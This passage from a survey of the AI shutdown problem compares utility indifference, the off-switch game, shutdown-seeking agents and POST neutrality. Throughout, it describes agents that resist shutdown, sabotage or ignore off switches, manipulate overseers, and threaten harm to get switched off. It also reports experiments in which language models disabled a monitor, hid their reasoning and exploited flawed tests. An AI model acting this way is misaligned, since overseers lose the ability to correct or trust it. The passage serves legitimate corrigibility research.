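The third condition is disputed. Thorstad drops it from his version of the problem because an agent whose actions would lead to a catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it. Soares and colleagues include it because an agent that gained from having its shutdown button pressed, but could not reach the button, might deliberately cause harm to make the programmers press it. Both concerns seem sound, and an agent could address both if it reported dangers honestly but gained nothing from the press itself.

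The simplest combination uses U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button and U<sub>S</sub> if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0. If the agent leaves the button alone, the chance that somebody presses it is 30 per cent. The agent can reduce that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent, but the effort lowers the value of normal operation to 9.

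| What the agent does | No bonus for shutdown | Fixed bonus of 20 | Bonus equal to the expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 7 | 13 | 10 |
| Tries to prevent a press | 8.1 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Tries to cause a press | 0.9 | 18.9 | 9 |

The agent works against the button when there is no bonus and works to get it pressed when the bonus is 20. Leaving the button alone is its best option only in the last column.

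The last column shows *utility indifference*, an idea that Stuart Armstrong had proposed some years before he worked with Orseau. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of betrayal. A capable system could respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If it were indifferent, it would have no reason to. In the button model, the agent receives on shutdown

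bonus = (expected U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses) − (expected U<sub>S</sub> if somebody presses)

which is exactly what it expects to lose by shutting down. Here that is 10 − 0 = 10 if it leaves the button alone, and 9 − 0 = 9 if it interferes. Adding up the two cases gives

EU(action) = P(press) × (U<sub>S</sub> + bonus) + P(no press) × U<sub>N</sub> = expected U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses

The agent's expected utility no longer depends on the chance of a press, so the agent will not give up anything to change that chance. It still shuts down after a press, because the bonus is then the same whatever it does next and only U<sub>S</sub> affects its choice.

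A fixed bonus of 10 would also have worked in this example, but only while normal operation was worth 10. If the agent won a lottery that made normal operation worth 100, it would have a strong reason to block the button. The bonus therefore has to change with the value the agent expects from normal operation.

### How indifference fails

The equation that makes the agent indifferent also makes it act, until someone presses the button, exactly as if nobody ever will. Suppose the button breaks, and the agent expects a utility of 10 if it leaves the button broken and 9.9 if it repairs it. The agent will leave it broken, which defeats much of the purpose. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia entry on the technique, describes the aim as building an agent that prefers to keep the switch and its effects in place even when it can modify itself.

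The same problem arises with the systems an agent builds. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that runs a building project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. It could design the software to halt the machines safely when somebody presses the button. Suppose the time and effort this takes reduce the agent's utility by 0.1, and U<sub>S</sub> assigns −1,000 if the machines keep running after a press.

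| Software | Value if nobody presses | U<sub>S</sub> if somebody presses | Bonus | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Ignores the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button. The penalty of 1,000 has no effect, because the bonus grows to offset it. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however large the penalty.

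Their last failure involves a coin. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the coin expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value "if nobody presses" is 10, and the bonus is 10 too:

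0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0 + 10) = 10

The agent builds the arm as though pressing the button could prevent bad luck. An agent that cannot reach the button might commit to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that people would shut it down.

Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be fixable and the machinery problem harder. A variant that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, which Carey and Everitt (2023) call *causal indifference* in *Human Control*, deals with both. The agent's plan has to do well in two imagined worlds, one where someone outside has set the button to "pressed" and one where they have set it to "not pressed". The agent has to ignore any influence it has on which world it will be in. In the "not pressed" world the coin still lands tails half the time, so the arm gains the agent nothing. Ignoring the button now scores 10 − 1,000 = −990 across the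 two worlds, while obeying it scores 9.9 + 0 = 9.9, so the agent writes the obedient software.

This raises the question of how much effort an agent should put into making sure it can shut down. Soares and colleagues warn against doing so "at all costs", since the agent could then use up valuable resources checking and rechecking its own off switch, like the broom that can never be quite certain the cauldron is full. They also leave open how to define U<sub>S</sub>. An agent in charge of a building site might endanger people if it dropped every control at once, but if it first had to dismantle what it had built, parts of the agent would keep running for hours or days.

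### Keeping the person informed

Causal indifference gives an agent no reason to tell people what they need to know in order to use the button well. Carey and Everitt's definition makes this part of the requirement. Their example is a future chatbot whose training rewards it for the time a person spends talking to it. It could get round a shutdown in two ways: by steering the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop, or by opening a new window after the person has asked. They set three conditions:

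- *Obedience.* If the person requests shutdown, the system shuts down with certainty, along with any agents it has created.
- *Vigilance.* The person requests shutdown whenever, on the information available to them, letting the system continue has a lower expected value for them than stopping it.
- *Caution.* Shutting the system down does not leave the person worse off, on average, than a neutral level that counts as 0.

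Without the caution requirement, an agent could obey perfectly and still never have to shut down, because it had made itself so indispensable that no sensible person would give the order.

Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the person is vigilant. They prove that such an agent benefits the person, or at least does no harm on average. The vigilant person asks the agent to stop whenever stopping is better, and the obedient agent stops. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore never worse on average than always stopping, which is acceptable because the agent is cautious.

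Suppose the chatbot's next hour is worth +10 to its user half the time and −20 the other half, and shutdown is worth 0. A user who can tell the two cases apart stops it in the bad ones and averages 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. A user who knows the odds but cannot tell the cases apart does best to stop it every time, and gets 0. If the chatbot has persuaded the user that nothing is wrong, the user always lets it run and averages −5. All three users have a working off switch, but the second and third, like Wiener's patient with locomotor ataxia, lack the information to use it well.

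Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown instructability is narrower than Soares and colleagues' definition in one respect, because it rules out only manipulation that keeps people from requesting a needed shutdown. In their example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If its benefits outweighed the harm, a vigilant person would let it continue. But their conditions refer to what an agent does, not what it intends, so people can test for them without looking inside it. The conditions apply to an agent and its supervisor together, so an agent may be shutdown instructable with one supervisor and not with another.

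Carey and Everitt also explain why obedience matters even in an agent with excellent judgement. They imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what he really wants, and then does the reverse of what he said. It shuts down exactly when it should. But if the user comes to want it simply to do what he says, it still does the opposite, and he would have been better off shutting it down. They prove that the agent's obedience and the user's vigilance are together necessary and sufficient to avoid this, as long as the change of mind doesn't make the user less vigilant.

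The definition is much easier to state than to implement. Vigilance and caution both refer to what is really good for the person. The one algorithm that Carey and Everitt show to be sound needs this information, and they admit that a designer who had it could build an agent to pursue that good directly and would have much less need for a shutdown command. They suggest approximations, such as training agents to spell out the consequences of their plans or having AI advisers debate them. Their theorem also requires vigilance to be certain. Bainbridge warned that people cannot watch a quiet display attentively for long, so an agent that had to ensure vigilance would need to stop and wait whenever its supervisor's attention lapsed.

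### Ranked values

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) tries to avoid needing a full account of human values by giving an agent a short list of safety values that always outrank its task. He first proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five conditions of the button model in every environment with these three features: shutting down earns 0 forever, a tampering action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any genuine reward, and some states that people regard as catastrophic earn a positive reward.

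The proof compares the values of the agent's options. Suppose the best genuine reward is 1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Working honestly forever is worth at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, tampering with the reward so that it is always 2.1 per step is worth 21, and shutting down is worth 0. The agent tampers if it can, and otherwise keeps working. If the designer of the environment makes a large reward available only through a catastrophe, the agent pursues the catastrophe.

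This result is less of an impossibility than it sounds, because it depends mostly on its assumptions. The agent avoids shutdown because shutdown gives no reward and every other option gives some. It tampers because it is assumed to count counterfeit reward as real, whereas an agent that judged the future by its present goal would have little reason to tamper. Nayebi's own solution is also a single number, a weighted sum of five scores. The proof rules out only a reward in which some other gain can outweigh safety.

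The five scores, in order of rank, are for deferring to the person, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. In the one-round version, the assistant can wait for approval, act at once and disable the switch, or turn itself off. Waiting scores +1 for deference and the other two score −1. Suppose the weights are 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1, the task score lies between −1 and 1, and the smallest penalty for an irreversible effect is 0.1. These weights satisfy Nayebi's conditions. The assistant loses 2 × 34 = 68 points by acting without approval, compared with waiting. It could gain at most 67, made up of 2 × 22 = 44 for truthfulness, 21 for avoiding irreversible effects and 2 for the task, so it always waits.

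"Always waits" means that a person approves every action, so Nayebi's agent is close to Karnofsky's tool and has the same problems of delay and habitual approval. Nayebi proves that corrigibility doesn't guarantee a good result. In his example, acting is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1, but the overseer approves everything. The outcome is always −2, even though the assistant defers, tells the truth and leaves the switch alone.

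For longer tasks, Nayebi proves that the chance of a violation stays small if the agent learns the five scores accurately and plans well. The margins between the weights must be large enough to outweigh everything the agent might gain later, and he notes that raising the weights can't achieve this once the discount factor γ is one half or more. With γ at one half, a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of its value, which is very short-sighted for an agent meant to carry out a project. For more patient agents, Nayebi proposes capping the rewards.

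The scheme stipulates that every agent the assistant creates inherit the same five values. Nayebi proves that if an attacker overwrites these values, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever misbehave, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Hudson's *corrigibility transformation* modifies almost any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts shutdown and other corrections. The designer first gives the agent a way to refuse corrections without effort or penalty, so it has no reason to use any other method, such as sabotaging the shutdown button or deceiving its operators. The designer then rewards each action with the value it would have had if the agent had refused, whether or not it does refuse, and adds a small bonus for accepting.

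In Hudson's main example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target. The direct route passes over a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a detour leads to a button that prevents such requests. Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour subtracts 1, the tile triggers a request half the time, and the bonus is 0.1.

| Action | Original goal | After the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
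| Direct route, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Detour to the button, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Detour to the button, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now takes the direct route and accepts shutdown if the request comes. Like utility indifference, the scheme makes up for what the agent loses by shutting down. But the agent receives its reward when it chooses an action, before the action has any effect, and it ignores later rewards. The agent can still act sensibly over the long term because the reward is a prediction of long-term value under the original goal.

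Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and does not reduce performance as long as nobody requests a correction. The proof assumes that the original goal assigns no value to its own survival, and that the agent's goal affects the world only through the agent's actions. A version that covers successor agents adds a penalty for creating agents that are not corrigible. The designer needs a list of the actions that would create such agents, and Hudson leaves open how to draw one up.

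The reward also does not fully protect the button. The agent will not give up any reward to prevent a correction, but the transformation does not discourage sabotage that loses it no reward. Hudson therefore recommends making any disruption of the channel reduce the agent's reward at least slightly. If the cable to the off switch lay across the shortest route, the agent would have a reason to cut it, even with no interest in avoiding shutdown. It would not repair the cable afterwards either, because the value of each action is calculated as if the agent will refuse correction, and repairs add nothing to that value. The transformation therefore does not meet the third of the four requirements from 2015 unless the original goal happens to include it.

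Hudson tested the idea in two grid worlds and on language models. In the shutdown grid, agents with the transformed goal usually behaved as intended, while agents with ordinary rewards, extra rewards for accepting shutdown or a built-in rule to accept it almost never did. In the language-model experiment, three models received programming tasks they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. They were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When told they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73 per cent of cases. When the instructions described the transformed goal instead, the figure fell to 1 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to almost none.

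This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because Hudson described the goal to the models rather than training them on it. They may have understood that their instructions favoured leaving the monitor alone, and none of the three versions of the test checked whether a plain request would have worked just as well. The models also still cheated in 92 per cent of cases. They had become willing to be caught, so preventing harm depended on the monitor catching them in time.

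## Agents that do not mind being shut down

Utility indifference compensates an agent for whatever it loses by shutting down, and the compensation has to be right in every situation. Other researchers have looked for agents that would not need compensation, such as one that treats a person's decision to stop it as useful advice, one that wants to stop, or one that has no preference about how long it runs. These proposals address machines that resist being stopped, but they do much less for a person who notices a problem too late or cannot reach the switch.

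### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the advice idea as a game between a person and a robot. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

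Suppose the robot thinks that its plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the person knows which. Then

acting at once = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

switching itself off = 0

waiting = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot gains 4 by waiting, because the person removes the bad cases. It doesn't need any special respect for people to wait. An oil company would wait for the results of a free geological survey before drilling for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting, and does strictly better if it thinks the plan could turn out well or badly.

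The coffee robot had a reason to block its button because it treated a press as a random accident. If the person in this game pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the robot would do better to act without waiting. The robot in this game has a reason to keep the switch only because the person's choice gives it information about the plan.

People make mistakes, however. Suppose the person decides wrongly in a share *e* of cases, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

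0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*

so the robot waits only while *e* is below 0.4. If the robot becomes 99 per cent confident that the plan is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10*e*, and the limit falls to 0.01. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, a robot that favours its plan waits only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A supervisor who is right 98 times out of 100 isn't good enough for a robot that is 99 per cent sure.

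This is sometimes the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to offer the child an off switch. But the robot applies the same test to everyone. If it is 99 per cent sure that a bad plan is good, it will disregard a competent engineer's attempt to switch it off, just as the car would disregard the toddler's.

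They also derive a general formula for a robot whose estimate of the plan's value follows a bell curve:

incentive to wait = (variance of the estimate) × (how closely the person's decisions follow the plan's value) − (size of the average estimate) × (chance that the person overrules the robot)

The first term is the value of the person's information, and the second is what the robot would lose if the same overruling happened at random. As the robot learns more about what people want, the variance shrinks, and so does the first term. A robot could therefore defer reliably when it is new but have little reason to defer after years of successful work.

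Designers might respond by keeping the robot very unsure of what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a designer who sells robots to customers with different tastes, where each robot gets a rough indication of what its customer wants. The robots were most useful when their uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened their incentive to wait but made them less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions a robot could choose from.

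### When a person's decision tells the agent too little

In the basic game, the person is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it can and then decide for itself. Suppose the person errs in 10 per cent of cases, so that waiting is worth 5. If the robot can run a perfect test that reduces the payoff by 0.5, the test is worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, so the robot does better to block the switch until the test is finished.

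Ryan Carey raised a more basic problem in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general scheme behind the off-switch game, in which a machine serves a person's goals and has to infer them from what the person does. Carey showed that a mistake in the machine's model of those goals can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. For example, suppose a travel assistant's designers assumed that its user could care only about price or only about speed. The assistant finds a flight that is both the cheapest and the fastest, but the user tells it to stop because he distrusts the airline's safety record. The assistant's model includes no reason to reject this flight, so it treats the command as a mistake and books the flight.

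The assistant is uncertain, but not about what matters. Soares and colleagues had made a similar point using the example of an agent that investigates which drugs satisfy people best. Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, carefully checked piece of software, rather than on a complete and accurate model of what people might want.

Even a correct model may not be enough if the machine knows things that the person doesn't. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes explicit the game's assumption that chance determines the plan's value and that the person knows this value but the machine does not. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber and colleagues (2024) instead gave each side private information and found that the machine may then avoid shutdown even when it is helping a perfectly rational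 person.

Suppose a program controls a pump, and pumping is worth +10 if it is safe and −10 if it is not. The supervisor knows only that 7 in 10 alarms are real. Pumping during an alarm is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4 on average, so she sensibly stops the pump whenever the alarm sounds. Now suppose the program has a sensor reading showing that this alarm is false. It gets 0 if it waits and 10 if it bypasses her, so it has a reason to bypass her even though she has made no mistake.

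Explaining the reading to her would solve the problem if she could understand and trust the explanation. But Garber and colleagues also found that limited communication can sometimes make the machine defer less. The more serious problem is that a program with a broken sensor would behave the same way, since it would also treat its own information as better than hers.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth used decision theory to challenge the argument. The robot waits because it values learning, and Neth argues that AI agents might not value it. Free information never hurts an agent that maximises expected utility, but under some other theories of rational choice, such as ones that give extra weight to bad outcomes, an agent can reasonably turn it down. Neth also objects that an agent that does value learning may not be certain that it will learn what people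 actually prefer, since, for example, a tired operator who presses the wrong button reveals very little about his preferences.

Hudson objects that the off-switch game's result applies only to a machine that already aims at what is good for the person, which nobody knows how to build reliably. A bottle-making machine that is uncertain how many bottles its owner wants might defer to him, but if its only goal is to make bottles, his displeasure gives it no relevant information. The game is therefore a good reason to build uncertainty into a machine whose purpose is roughly right, but that uncertainty offers little protection if the purpose is wrong in a way the designers never considered.

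### Agents that want to be shut down

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson (2025), in *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, propose giving an agent the single final goal of being shut down. People control the switch and press it when the agent has done its work, so the agent works in order to be shut down. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, credit Martin, Everitt and Hutter with a similar suggestion in 2016.

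A shutdown-seeking agent must be prevented from pressing its own off switch, whereas the usual problem is to prevent an agent from disabling the switch. Suppose shutdown is worth 1 to the agent and loses 1 per cent of its value for each hour of delay. Doing a ten-hour job and then shutting down is worth 0.99^10 ≈ 0.904, but an agent that can switch itself off gets 1 immediately and does no work. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes the agent in Martin, Everitt and Hutter's model as "suicidal", since it shuts down at once if it can.

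Goldstein and Robinson see an agent's goal of shutting itself down as a useful tripwire. If the agent becomes able to escape its restrictions, it uses that ability to switch itself off, and its developers learn that the restrictions have failed. An agent with an unbounded goal would instead use that ability to acquire resources.

The danger is that the agent may force people to shut it down. If it can alarm its operators so badly that they are sure to press the switch within two hours, doing so is worth 0.99² ≈ 0.980, more than finishing the job. Soares and colleagues had the same worry about their button model. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can solve this problem, but the obvious remedies have awkward consequences.

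Operators could make threats less rewarding by shutting down a threatening agent only 90 per cent of the time and otherwise leaving it running for good. The threat would then be worth 0.9 × 0.980 ≈ 0.882, and the agent would do better to finish the job. But the off switch would be a poor safety device, because one time in ten the operators would deliberately keep running a machine that had just started to cause harm. They would also have to convince the agent beforehand that they would do this.

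Alternatively, designers could give the agent a harmless way to get shut down, such as a request that is always granted. It would have to work within two hours to be at least as attractive as the threat. But then the agent would also prefer it to any job that took longer than two hours. The proposal seems better suited to short jobs and to agents with few ways to threaten people.

A shutdown-seeking agent has the advantage of limited ambitions. It needs to do only enough damage to make people switch it off, and it has no use for power afterwards. But if the agent controls a power station, for example, even that much damage may be a serious accident. The wording of the goal also matters. An agent that wants to *stay* off has a reason to make sure that nobody can ever restart it, and it can always try to become a little more certain of this.

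An agent that wants only to be switched off will do its job just well enough to get its operators to press the shutdown button. If they can't tell a sound bridge design from one that merely looks sound, the agent has no reason to produce the sound one. Cullen and colleagues also mention a milder proposal by David Dalrymple (2022), who would put a time limit in the utility function so that the agent prefers shutdown after a certain period. Until then, it would have the same reasons as an ordinary agent to avoid being stopped.

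### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley's first theorem applies to an agent that has a preference about whether somebody presses its shutdown button. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have no such preference. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is the agent's run from start to shutdown. A delivery robot with these preferences would rather deliver ten parcels than eight in a five-hour run. It has no preference between a five-hour run and a six-hour run, however many parcels it delivers in either.

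Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two identical ten-pound notes will choose the one that comes with an extra penny, but someone who can't decide between a holiday in Rome and a new bicycle will usually still be undecided if the shop adds a free bell. Thornley's robot is like the second person, because an extra parcel in the longer run does not make it prefer that run. His second theorem assumes that an agent always either prefers one of two prospects or is indifferent between them, and POST avoids the theorem by dropping that assumption.

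Cullen and colleagues define preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. An agent that satisfies POST, if it knows exactly what each action will lead to, therefore picks a run length at random and then does as well as it can within that length.

Usually an agent can only change the chances of a longer or shorter run. Thornley proves that POST and some other conditions together make the agent maximise expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths. The agent adds up its expected scores for each length without weighting them by how likely that length is. The table gives an invented example.

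| | Leave the shutdown time alone | Pay to make a long run more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the run is short | 2 | 1.5 |
| Score if the run is long | 6 | 5.5 |
| Chance of a long run | 20% | 90% |
| Ordinary expected score | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Sum over the two lengths | 8 | 7 |

An ordinary agent gives something up to run longer because this raises its expected score from 2.8 to 5.1. Thornley's agent compares a score of 8 with a score of 7 and leaves the shutdown time alone. It behaves roughly like a person who is certain that nothing he does can change his chance of dying at any moment. Unlike that person, it needs no false belief to behave this way and can know that it could delay the shutdown.

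The agent reliably refrains from interfering with shutdown only if interfering takes effort. If it takes none, interfering and not interfering have the same sum, and the agent may choose either. In practice most ways of resisting shutdown take some effort, and hiding them takes more, but a designer would still have to make sure that every way does. Hudson's transformation has the same weakness.

Hudson also objects that the agent may treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. Suppose people have ordered a shutdown that has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The agent can spend its last minute saving its users' files, which is worth 1 if the shutdown works, or preparing the next stage of its project, which is worth 5 if the shutdown fails. Weighting these values by their probabilities favours the files, but Thornley's agent compares 1 with 5 and works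 on the project. Designers could reduce the scores for longer runs by fixed weights, which would act as probabilities. But they could not let the weights follow the real probabilities, because the agent would once again have a reason to influence those probabilities.

### Training an agent to choose at random

An agent trained in the usual way learns to pick whichever length pays best. To prevent this, Thornley and his collaborators use a reward that falls when the agent keeps choosing the same length. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row. In the grid games, it walks around a board collecting coins, and can step on a button that delays its shutdown. For collecting a coin of value *c* in round *i*, it receives

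reward = λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, *k* is the number of available lengths, and *a* is how often it has already chosen this length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run and a coin worth 4 in a long run. Dividing by *m* turns both values into 1, so the long run gives no extra reward. Now let λ be 0.9, and suppose the agent has chosen the long run in each of the first four rounds. In the fifth, the reward is 0.9^(4 − 2) = 0.81 for another long run and 0.9^(0 − 2) ≈ 1.23 for a short one. If the agent had chosen each length twice, the reward would be 1 for either.

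An agent that remembered its earlier choices could alternate between run lengths, so the training hides those choices to make it choose at random. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) tried the method on simple agents that stored their behaviour in a table and learned a single grid. The agents learned to vary their run length and to collect the coins.

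Cullen and colleagues tested whether the behaviour carries over to unfamiliar grids. They trained neural networks on 976 grids with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 others. An agent's *usefulness* is the share of the available coins it collects, given the length it has chosen. *Neutrality* measures how random the choice of length is. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90 per cent of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

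| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness on new grids | Neutrality on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, Thornley's reward | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, Thornley's reward | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The new reward made the agents much more neutral, though not completely. It also made them better at collecting coins for their chosen length on grids they had not trained on, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so choosing randomly probably kept the agents with the new reward from memorising those grids too closely.

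Cullen and colleagues then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the game with five possible answers. In 1,000 new cases, it chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, and never chose any of the three bad answers. They also gave models the option of influencing a human overseer, which would raise their expected reward but reduce oversight. The model trained with Thornley's reward chose this in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 91 per cent for a model trained with the ordinary reward. This is a limited success, because the theory predicts 0 per cent and a model that had only learned to pick between two options at random would have scored about 50.

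A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* includes a better test, on two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained the models on 2,048 prompts and tested them on other kinds of tasks. In 500 of the test prompts, the model could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score for each possible run length, as in the invented example above. Doing so always raised the expected score.

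| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long run | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of prompts where paying is the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

The training prompts had not involved chance, so the models applied what they had learned to a new kind of choice. General randomness does not explain the result, because it would have moved both models towards 0.5, whereas Qwen went past 0.5 and Llama moved further away from it. A model that picks its answers according to these probabilities would still give something up to influence its shutdown in roughly a quarter of cases.

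Control prompts suggest that the two models learned different things. As Thornley's theory predicts, Qwen favoured influencing the shutdown when this improved its score for each length, was close to indifferent when it made no difference, and weakly avoided it when it lowered the score. Llama became reluctant to influence the shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for each length. It may have learned to avoid anything that changes the shutdown time. That habit could be useful, but it isn't the preference the researchers were trying to instil, and nobody has shown how well it would persist in an unfamiliar situation.

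All this evidence comes from grids and multiple-choice questions that state the scores and probabilities. None of the language models was doing real work with access to its own off switch. Cullen and colleagues list longer tasks, such as operating a computer, as future work.

### What a neutral agent gives up

Thorstad argues that these agents pay for their neutrality with worse performance, and that the usefulness score hides it. In his example, an agent's run lasts two steps, or five if it steps on a button that delays shutdown. In five steps it can collect both coins on the grid. Suppose that it can reach only one in two steps. An ordinary agent always presses the button and collects 2 coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time, and on average collects

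0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5

Both agents get the maximum score for usefulness, because each collects every coin it can in a run of the length it has chosen. If the longer run offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral agent an average of 50.5. The number of coins the neutral agent forgoes can grow without limit. With two equally likely lengths, it forgoes at most half the coins on average, but with ten it could forgo nearly nine-tenths.

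Thorstad compares the agent to a man who reasons that he should not pay his taxes because, whether or not he is jailed, he will be better off having kept the money. The man ignores the fact that refusing to pay makes jail more likely, just as a neutral agent ignores the fact that pressing the button makes a longer run more likely. The comparison is accurate, but the agent is designed to ignore this connection, because an agent that took it into account would also have a reason to disable its off switch.

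It is harder to tell whether designers can limit this neutrality to off switches. A robot with a low battery may have to make a detour to the charger. If an empty battery counts as the end of its run, a neutral robot will not give up anything to recharge. Designers could instead treat a robot with an empty battery as still running but scoring nothing, which would give it a reason to charge. They would need to decide, for every way a machine can stop, whether stopping that way counts as the end of its run.

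Cullen and colleagues had answered the general complaint before Thorstad made it. They accept that the number of coins collected is closer to what people normally mean by usefulness. But an agent can do well on that measure only if it prefers longer runs, which is the preference they want to remove. They also rely on Thornley's argument that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense. A person who is certain he cannot affect his chance of dying still has every reason to do good work in the time he has. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested whether neutral agents are useful in this sense, but they say they plan to.

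Their answer is convincing for jobs where success depends on how well the agent uses its time, such as choosing a better route or writing better code. It is weaker for jobs that turn out to need more time than anyone expected. People can recover much of the loss by deciding themselves how long the agent runs. In Thorstad's grid, they could schedule the shutdown after five steps. But they have to realise that the extra time is worthwhile, and a neutral agent has no reason to make an effort to tell them.

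### Assumptions and costs compared

The three designs differ in how much they would give up to repair a broken off switch. In the original example, the robot in the off-switch game would give up as many as 4 points, the difference in value between waiting for a perfect supervisor and acting alone. A shutdown-seeking agent would give up almost anything. A neutral agent would give up nothing, because a repair only changes how long it is likely to run. It therefore depends the most on people to maintain its switch.

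| Design | What has to be true | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain agent in the off-switch game | It aims at what is good for people, its doubts cover the mistakes it might make, and it trusts people's judgement enough | Delay, and poorer work if it is more uncertain than it should be |
| Shutdown-seeking agent | People control the switch, and finishing the job is its best way to get them to press it | Work that only has to satisfy the person at the switch, and the risk of a forced shutdown |
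| Neutral agent | Training instils the right preferences, they survive in new situations, and interference always costs something | Gains that depend on the agent extending its own run |

The designs also differ in how much they depend on people getting the agent's purpose right. The off-switch game needs an agent that already cares about the right thing in general, while the other two proposals are meant to work even if it doesn't. Cullen and colleagues describe neutrality as a backstop, so that an agent with badly wrong ideas about what to do in a five-hour run would still not fight to extend it to six.

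Training an agent to be reliably neutral is useful as a backstop only if it is easier than training it to want the right things, and it might turn out to be just as hard. Thornley expects it to be easier because a trainer can see exactly how long a run lasted and reward the agent accurately, but cannot measure as directly whether the agent acted well. Neutrality is also a fairly simple rule, which may help it carry over to new situations. This is plausible, but Llama's behaviour on the control prompts shows that a model can learn a similar rule instead. Cullen and colleagues plan to compare neutrality with other conditions to find out which carries over best.

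Neutrality also does not stop an agent from delegating its work to other agents. In a reply posted with the later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a defender of the proposal concedes that under POST alone, a neutral agent would create helpers if doing so improved its score for every length of run. The defender argues that this is not too worrying, because the easiest helper to make is an exact copy, which would also be neutral, and because a neutral agent would not give anything up to hide its helpers from people in order to run longer. But agents today can often start other models as easily as they can copy themselves, and those models may not have been trained to be neutral.

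## Whether current AI models stop when told

In theory, whether an agent resists being stopped depends on what it would gain by continuing to run and on its other goals. Researchers can't observe either directly in a language model, so they give the model a task, announce a shutdown before it has finished, and see what it does.

### A shutdown halfway through the problems

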